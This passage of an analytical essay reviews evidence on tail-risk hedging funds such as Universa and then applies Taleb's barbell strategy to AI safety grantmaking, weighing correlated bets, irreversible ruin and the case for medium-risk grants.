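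Universa replies that the conventional method can be just as misleading. Its chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, gave the example of a client who hedges $1 billion with $5 million. The hedge returns 4,000 percent in March, and the client withdraws $200 million, then loses the remaining $5 million in the rally that follows. The client is $195 million ahead, but compounding a 4,000 percent gain with a 100 percent loss gives a return of −100 percent. Yarckin is right, though $195 million is only 19.5 percent of the amount protected.

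Universa wants clients to judge a hedge by the compound growth of the whole portfolio. That is the right standard, but its published figures describe a model portfolio. In January 2023 Spitznagel wrote that a portfolio with 98 percent in the S&P 500 and 2 percent in Universa would have returned 11.8 percent a year over 15 years, against 9.6 percent for the index alone. The calculation assumes that the client tops up the hedge or takes profits every quarter, and clients' results differ because Universa tailors its hedges. Outsiders cannot reproduce the strategy because Spitznagel won't even confirm that it uses out-of-the-money options, according to *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day*.

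### AQR's tests and Edesess's backtest

AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) argued that long declines harm investors more than sudden crashes. It used several decades of data to compare various defenses with a portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds, over bad periods lasting from a week to ten years. Puts easily did best in short declines but fell behind in bad periods longer than about three years, Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko report in *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return fire up the black swan*. AQR sells funds that use trend following, which buys what has been rising across many markets and bets against what has been falling. This strategy did better over the long periods.

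Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues also found puts expensive, calling short-dated S&P 500 puts the most reliable defense but the most costly in *The Best of Strategies for the Worst of Times*. By their figures for 1985 to 2018, as reported by Alpha Architect (2019), the puts gained an average of 42.4 percent in crashes but returned −7.4 percent over all periods. Several of these researchers worked for Man Group, which runs trend-following funds.

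Taleb dismissed AQR's comparison as one between boxed wine and Bordeaux. Edesess, who had earlier criticized the barbell's yearly floor, sided with Taleb and complained that AQR's first paper did not specify its options. *Tail Risk Hedging* did, but its main strategy was to buy one-month puts with strike prices 5 percent below the market, and none of its alternatives used strike prices more than 20 percent below. Such puts are a costly way to insure against moderate falls and are probably quite unlike what Universa buys.

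Edesess ran his own test using historical option prices from the Chicago Board Options Exchange. At the start of each year, he spent 3.33 percent of the portfolio on a two-year put option with a strike price about 60 percent below the market, and invested the rest in the S&P 500.

| Period | Hedged stocks | 60/40 | Stocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to May 2020, per year | 9.4% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
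| The same without 2020, per year | 8.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| November 2007 to February 2009, total | −31.8% | −33.3% | −52.2% |
| February to March 2020, total | 13.5% | −12.3% | −20.9% |

In the table, the hedge lowered returns by 0.2 points a year up to the end of 2019 and prevented about 20 points of loss in the financial crisis. That made it cheap insurance, and much cheaper than the 60/40 portfolio, which prevented about as much loss but lowered returns by 1.7 points a year. The hedge raised returns above those of stocks only because of 2020. These results support a narrower conclusion than Edesess's, which was that Taleb was right and that Cliff Asness, the AQR co-founder who had argued with Taleb on Twitter, was wrong.

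Hindsight may also have made the result look better than it should. Edesess considered his choice of option reasonable partly because its gain in 2020 resembled Universa's, so that year's good result isn't independent evidence. He also warned that these options trade thinly and that their prices would rise if many investors wanted them.

Actual tail-risk funds had a less impressive record. Nicolas Rabener of FactorResearch compared them with cash-like assets from 2007 to 2020 and found similar risk-return ratios and drawdowns. He concluded that short-term bonds would have provided similar benefits.

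### CalPERS's exit before the crash

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, hired Universa and another firm, LongTail Alpha, in 2017. It gave Universa notice in October 2019 and no longer had Universa's hedge by January 2020. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* reported that the hedge would have paid more than $1 billion in March. CalPERS kept LongTail's hedge until the end of that month and made several hundred million dollars.

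Its chief investment officer, Ben Meng, defended the exit at CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), citing Ilmanen's survey. He put the expected cost of such hedges at 3 to 5 percent of the protected amount each year, when stocks might return only 6 or 7 percent. Universa disputed this, and in Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*, Yarckin put the annual cost of its hedge at 1 to 1.5 percent while CalPERS was a client. That difference could determine whether the hedge is worth buying.

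Meng's argument about size is harder to answer. He doubted that the options market could support a hedge large enough to matter. At its peak, Universa's hedge covered about $5 billion of the $200 billion that CalPERS held in stocks. CalPERS was down $67 billion at one point in the crash, so the missed payout would have offset about 1.5 percent of the loss.

Meng also said that CalPERS's alternatives, long-term Treasury bonds and a more defensive selection of shares, had saved more than $11 billion during the crash. Taleb replied that these alternatives would have cost $30 billion in underperformance in previous years. Meng was defending his own decision, and Taleb was defending his firm's product. Meng's warning against judging a decision by its result is good advice, but it also applies to the $11 billion he said CalPERS had saved, not only to the $1 billion it missed.

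### Results since 2020

In the next big decline, in 2022, stocks fell slowly as central banks raised interest rates, and Bloomberg reported that there wasn't enough volatility for most tail-risk strategies to pay off. Universa says it aims to profit only in the worst sell-offs.

In April 2025, new US tariffs caused a sharper fall. The S&P 500 was down 11 percent at one point but recovered almost completely by the end of the month (Rimmer, 2025, *Amid the chaos of April, this fund returned 25% to investors*). One of Universa's investors told Reuters that the firm had made 100 percent on capital that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*. Spitznagel declined to confirm the figure. For a client with a 3.3 percent stake, that return would add 3.3 points to the whole portfolio. On the much smaller base implied by the March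 2020 figures, it would add only about a third of a point.

The fund in Rimmer's headline belongs to Ambrus, a smaller rival. Citing the firm's April 2026 letter, deBoer-Jones reports in *April 2025 Vol Event Drove +25.21% Single-Month Gain At Kris Sidial’s Ambrus* that the fund gained another 5.1 percent in March 2026 and 53.5 percent after fees over 24 months. This is an excellent result for a tail-risk fund, though the period included three bursts of volatility and the figures are the firm's own.

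Longer records still support the critics. *The Best Defensive Strategies* (Baltussen, Martens and van der Linden, 2026) examined defenses against market declines since 1800, although its data on puts begin only in 1986. According to Powell's *Portfolio insurance*, the study scaled every strategy to the same volatility and found that puts with strike prices 5 percent below the market, renewed monthly, lost 2.5 percent a year through 2021 but gained 13.7 percent across stock declines of more than 20 percent. Trend following gained 19.3 percent on average in the eight worst declines since 1800 of a portfolio with 60 percent in stocks and 40 percent in bonds. The study leaves out trading costs, and its researchers work for Robeco and Northern Trust, which sell related products.

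The researchers say puts did poorly because many of the worst declines were slow. If the market falls 4 percent every month for a year, an investor loses 39 percent, but monthly puts with strike prices 5 percent below the market never pay out.

The best recent argument for buyers is that such tests include the losses from betting against stocks. A put is partly a bet of this kind, which loses money on average because stocks tend to rise. An investor can cancel that part by buying some extra stock alongside the put. Dubach cites 40 years of data from the hedge fund One River, in which adding puts adjusted this way to the S&P 500 raised the total return and reduced drawdowns. One River trades volatility for its clients, so it too has an interest in the answer.

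## The barbell applied to AI safety research and strategy

Few people have applied the barbell to AI safety by name. The clearest example comes from Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the field's largest funder. He recalls in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the organization's best grants to form a barbell. The safe side was heavily studied charities like those the evaluator GiveWell recommends, such as ones that hand out bed nets against malaria. The risky side was grants with a small chance of an enormous payoff, especially those meant to reduce global catastrophic risks. He wanted to avoid the middle, which included policy advocacy and scientific research, because it carried some risk and gave poor feedback without enough upside to compensate.

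Berger has since dropped the barbell idea and now thinks good grants exist at every level of risk. Even his original version applied it to a whole philanthropic budget, with work on catastrophic risks at the risky end.

Other explicit uses of the barbell concern a person's own prospects. *Prediction is Cheap, Strategy is Key*, an essay on careers, recommends protecting oneself by learning the AI skills that employers currently value, and spending a little time on something most people neglect. The essayist spends 10 to 15 percent of working time on the life sciences. The safe side looks weak, since skills that employers want today may be the first to lose their value if AI improves quickly. *Barbells*, a newsletter post, also presents the strategy as a way to survive an AI boom and bust.

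Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, recommends something close to a barbell in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), though he doesn't use the word. He suggests giving 70 percent to charities with strong evidence, 20 to 30 percent through funds that make many risky grants, and up to 10 percent directly to "moonshots". A commenter asked why donors need the safe core at all. That is a good question, because an investor who loses everything can't invest again, while a donor intends to part with the money anyway. Lewars replied that he hadn't wanted to recommend something so extreme to donors he knew nothing about. His article contains a better answer. He thinks most donors who took venture-capital risks would quit within a year, because failed grants are embarrassing. If a safe core keeps them giving, it prevents a kind of ruin.

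### Hits-based giving

The closest established practice is hits-based giving. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves.

The funder has kept this policy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one is certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The organization has no inherent preference for low or high risk, so it has no protected safe side. It does look for grants whose worst plausible outcome is acceptable, which is the closest it comes to a limit on losses.

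Suppose a funder has $10 million and the true chance of the risky grant succeeding is 5 percent, not 10. Ten risky grants would prevent 2,500 deaths on average. Nine safe grants and one risky one would prevent 4,750 on average, and 4,500 even if the risky grant failed. But if the true chance is 20 percent, the ten risky grants would prevent 10,000 deaths on average and the barbell only 5,500. Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favor safer grants. A barbell limits the damage from such errors even if the funder doesn't know whether its estimates are too high or too low, but it also gives up most of the gain when the risky grants are better than expected.

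Coefficient Giving also divides its money among worldviews, such as one that gives weight to animals as well as people. This protects it against having the wrong values but doesn't guarantee a minimum result, because the grants under each worldview can still fail.

### Whether AI safety has a safe side

The barbell needs a safe side that stays safe if the bets fail, losses limited to the stake, bets that fail independently, and gains many times the stake. A funder can easily protect its own money by keeping it in Treasury bills, but it can't protect people from an AI catastrophe as easily. Bed nets save lives whether or not AI research succeeds, but a large enough catastrophe could later kill the people they saved.

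AI safety has no equivalent of a Treasury bill, which would be a method that reliably keeps very capable systems under control. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues that, with anything like current theory, an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. On that view, a funder who puts 90 percent of a budget into established methods is funding work that will fail when it matters most.

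Not building such systems is a more plausible safe side. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, prioritizes restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). If every developer stopped, that would protect against this particular danger. But a funder can't buy a worldwide halt the way an investor buys a Treasury bill. It can only pay people to argue for a halt, and they may not succeed.

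Defenders of the financial barbell say that the rule requires only the safest option available. This argument works for Treasury bills because their risk of default is tiny. A defender of the analogy to AI safety can make the same argument, but it is much less convincing for a safety method that might fail 40 percent of the time.

Taleb's insured version of the barbell, which adds crash protection to risky assets, fits better. An older survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, described the large AI companies as "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. According to the survey, this approach assumes no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible misgeneralization, where a system learns the wrong lesson from training and nobody can correct it. The most valuable long shots would then be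 projects that still work if one of those assumptions is false, much as a put option pays when shares collapse. Unlike the seller of a put, who is contractually obliged to pay, a research project may produce nothing in the situation it was meant for.

### When the bets fail together

Ten projects that each have a 5 percent chance of success give a 40 percent chance of at least one success if they are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being true, and all work if it is, the chance is only 5 percent. There are many possibilities in between:

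| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The expected number of successes is 0.5 in every row. A funder who cares only about the total benefit would be indifferent among the rows if each success added the same amount. But if the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe, a second success may add little to the first, so the funder should pay a good deal for independence among the projects. In the last row, replacing one of the ten projects with one that is equally unlikely to succeed but rests on a different assumption raises the chance of at least one success from 5 to almost 10 percent.

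The same arithmetic shows whether long shots are worth taking money from the main approach. Suppose established methods have a 60 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and diverting a tenth of their budget lowers this to 58. Ten independent long shots, each with a 5 percent chance of preventing it alone, would raise the overall chance to about 75 percent. If the ten all depend on one assumption and succeed or fail together, the overall chance is about 60 percent, so the funder has gained almost nothing. Both figures assume that the long shots are no more likely to fail when the established methods do.

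Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for having teams work from different perspectives and assumptions, because this makes it more likely that some of them will be right. This argument supports diversification but doesn't require avoiding medium-risk projects.

Small donors have trouble diversifying enough. Lewars uses venture capital as a guide, where about 4 percent of investments return more than ten times the money. At that rate, a donor who makes five independent grants has an 82 percent chance of no big success, and would need 17 grants for even odds of at least one. Pooled funds can make that many grants, but a fund whose staff share one theory of AI may choose projects that all fail for the same reason.

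Reliance on a few large funders may have a similar effect. A rough sum of Manifund's figures puts Coefficient's share of AI safety grant money at about 70 percent in 2025, though it should fall to a little over half in 2026. Even if a funder backs many theories, its blind spots affect all of its grants.

Taleb's recent remarks on AI markets support spreading bets for a related reason. In Fortune (2025), he observed that the first company into a technology often loses, as the search engine AltaVista did to Google. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg in February 2026 that investors were overestimating how long the AI leaders would last. In October he added that nobody can forecast which innovations will make AI really effective, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. If that is true of products, it is probably true of safety methods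 too. But research funders have an advantage over shareholders, because they only need someone to find a method that works and others to adopt it, whichever company profits.

### Losses larger than the stake

A funder who gives $100,000 to a failed project loses only that amount, but other people may lose more. A clumsy campaign can turn politicians against a good policy, and research intended to make AI safer can also make it more capable. One commenter on *Defining alignment research*, a post about what the term should cover, thought scalable oversight was likely to be more useful for capabilities than agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and choose. If so, scalable oversight, which the survey found companies rely on most, has larger side effects than agent foundations.

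Funders know that a grant can do harm beyond the loss of the money, whereas an option buyer can lose only what the option cost. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organizers asked a panel of nine outside organizations about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was in dispute. Panel members could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but they could not block a grant.

Taleb has a stricter rule for the worst cases. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish between local, recoverable harm and "ruin", which is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, but if an action might cause ruin, they want its proponents to establish its safety with near-certainty before anyone goes ahead. They would therefore severely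 limit genetically modified crops but not treat nuclear power the same way, because they consider its possible harm more limited and better understood.

They argue that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of ruin. After 10,000 times the chance is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. Any excuse for taking one such risk applies equally to the next, so they conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that a permanent loss is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

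A bet that could cause irreversible, system-wide ruin does not belong on the risky side of the barbell, however little money it takes. Most safety research poses no such risk. For example, a failed attempt to understand the inside of a small model wastes some money and time. But the rule would exclude a project that might release an uncontrollable system, even if the project had a good chance of making AI safer.

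The argument has two weaknesses. First, ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If each risk were half the previous one, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. Second, treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it impossible to choose when every option carries some risk of ruin. A safety experiment might have a tiny chance of causing a disaster and a larger chance of preventing one, so abandoning it would be more dangerous than running it. Taleb and colleagues could reply that society should not build the dangerous systems at all, and their burden of proof does fall most naturally on the builders. But a funder who can't stop the builders still has to compare the two risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2023), which applies its argument to AI, has a more flexible principle, that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence we should need before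 taking a risk seriously.

### Large gains and the case for the middle

Some research grants have achieved far more than their size would suggest. Coefficient began funding David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. In AI safety, Berger cites a training program, now called MATS, that his organization supported in 2019. It has trained hundreds of researchers, over 80 percent of whom went on to work in the field. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't measure how much safer AI has become. A safety funder may never find out whether a bet succeeded, whereas an option holder can check the option's price every day and learns its payoff when it expires.

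Taleb objects to the middle because it can hide losses far larger than anyone estimated. This objection is also weaker for research than for investments. Unless a moderately ambitious project can hurt other people, a $1 million grant for it can lose at most $1 million, even if the funder badly misjudged its chances. Berger changed his mind about the middle because of results, including his organization's support for housing reform, which helped bring about a major California zoning law. He now thinks such grants can compete with selected global health charities.

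*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* offers a different reason to prefer extremes, for a funder with two goals. Imagine a specialist project in the 99th percentile for one goal and the 50th for the other, and a compromise project in the 90th percentile for both. If the two scores are unrelated, about one project in a hundred reaches the 99th percentile on a given goal, and about as many reach the 90th on both. If scores are normally distributed, adding each project's two scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean, gives 2.6 for the compromise and 2.3 for the specialist. With a typical fat-tailed distribution (a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1), the specialist totals 11.2 and the compromise 7.2, on a scale where the median project scores 1 on each goal.

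The argument favors specialized projects, which needn't be either very safe or very risky, and it requires someone to recognize the best ones in advance. A commenter on *Fat tails discourage compromise* who applied it to biological risks doubted that anyone could tell a 99th-percentile project from a 70th-percentile one. If the specialized project is in the 70th percentile for its main goal, it scores 2.7, while a project in the 70th percentile for both goals scores 3.4. AI safety funders often have the same difficulty, because the catastrophes they most want to prevent have not happened, so there is no record of which methods work.
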